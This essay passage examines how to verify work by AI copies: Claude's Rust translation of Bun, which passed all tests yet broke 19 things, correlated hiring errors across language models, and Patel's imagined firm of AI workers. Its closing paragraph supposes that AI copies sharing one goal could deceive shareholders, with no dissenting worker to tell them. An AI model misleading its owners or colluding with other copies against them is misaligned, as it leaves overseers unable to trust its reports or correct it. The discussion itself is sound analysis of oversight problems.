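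Bun's test suite was harder to satisfy. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and the new program. On one version of Linux, it had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 still did. Before he accepted the new code, Sumner himself checked that the tests were running. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

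The translation passed every test but broke at least 19 things that used to work. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One instruction ran in the version of Bun that developers use for testing but was missing from the version that users receive. In another case, a copy had filled in a temporary value of 64, far below the original, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. The copy had openly and honestly written in a comment that the value was a stand-in until a later phase, but nobody acted on it.

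Sumner mainly needed to show that the new program did what the old one had done, and the tests were much better evidence of that than the copies' own statements. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why the tests had missed so many bugs in the old code if they were good enough to check a million lines of new code. He is right that passing them did not prove the new code correct, as the 19 faults show. After the merge, Sumner added 11 rounds of security review and a program that feeds Bun random input around the clock.

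Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success. Two outsiders have confirmed parts of his account. Prisma, whose hosting service runs on Bun, found that the new version behaved better than the old one under the conditions it cared about, but warned that people still had to review the translated code. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new Bun since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the stable release of the new Bun on 20 August.

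### Work that nobody can check quickly

Sumner could compare the new program with a finished one, but someone who asks whether an airlift can last the winter, or which applicant will do a job well, has no such comparison to make.

Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to choose whom to interview for the same kind of job. Each firm invited the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have been rejected by every firm (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent were rejected by every firm. Some of these applicants were probably a bad match for the job, so some of the rejections were probably correct. But a firm that wrongly rejects someone never sees how well that person would have worked, and the other firms' rejections would make its decision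 look right.

Patel agrees that a firm of copies needs an outside measure of success, and he uses profit and loss. He calls this check slower than internal planning but unbiased. The RAF could compare its crews' reports with photographs within weeks of a raid, but a bad investment may take years to show up as a loss. Until then, the firm's leaders have only the copies' reports to judge it by.

### What greater capability would change

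What follows is inference, because nobody has tested an organisation of the kind Patel imagines.

Far more capable copies would probably make better use of their information. In the example of the 100 doubts, if the orchestrator could check each one with a tenth of the effort, any doubt with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being right would be worth reporting, so all 100 subagents would report. More capable models would also leave out less. In Liu's games, the strongest model lost the smallest share of what it had learned. But an organisation with better copies may give them more work, which would also give the orchestrator more to read.

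Better models would make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the remaining mistakes would be ones that other good models also make. Asking another copy would then reveal less and less, and checking against the world would become more valuable.

Even a highly intelligent reader cannot recover evidence that nobody recorded. A very capable staff in Tokyo might have rejected the claims from the battle off Formosa, but it would still have needed search aircraft to count the surviving carriers.

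Greater capability also would not ensure that the goal the copies shared was the one their owners intended. Patel expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI workers, who would know everything that happened in the firm, and the shareholders outside it, who would know almost nothing. The copies could be honest with one another and still mislead the shareholders. When people in a human firm deceive its owners, an employee who disagrees sometimes tells the owners. They could not count on that if every worker shared the same goal.
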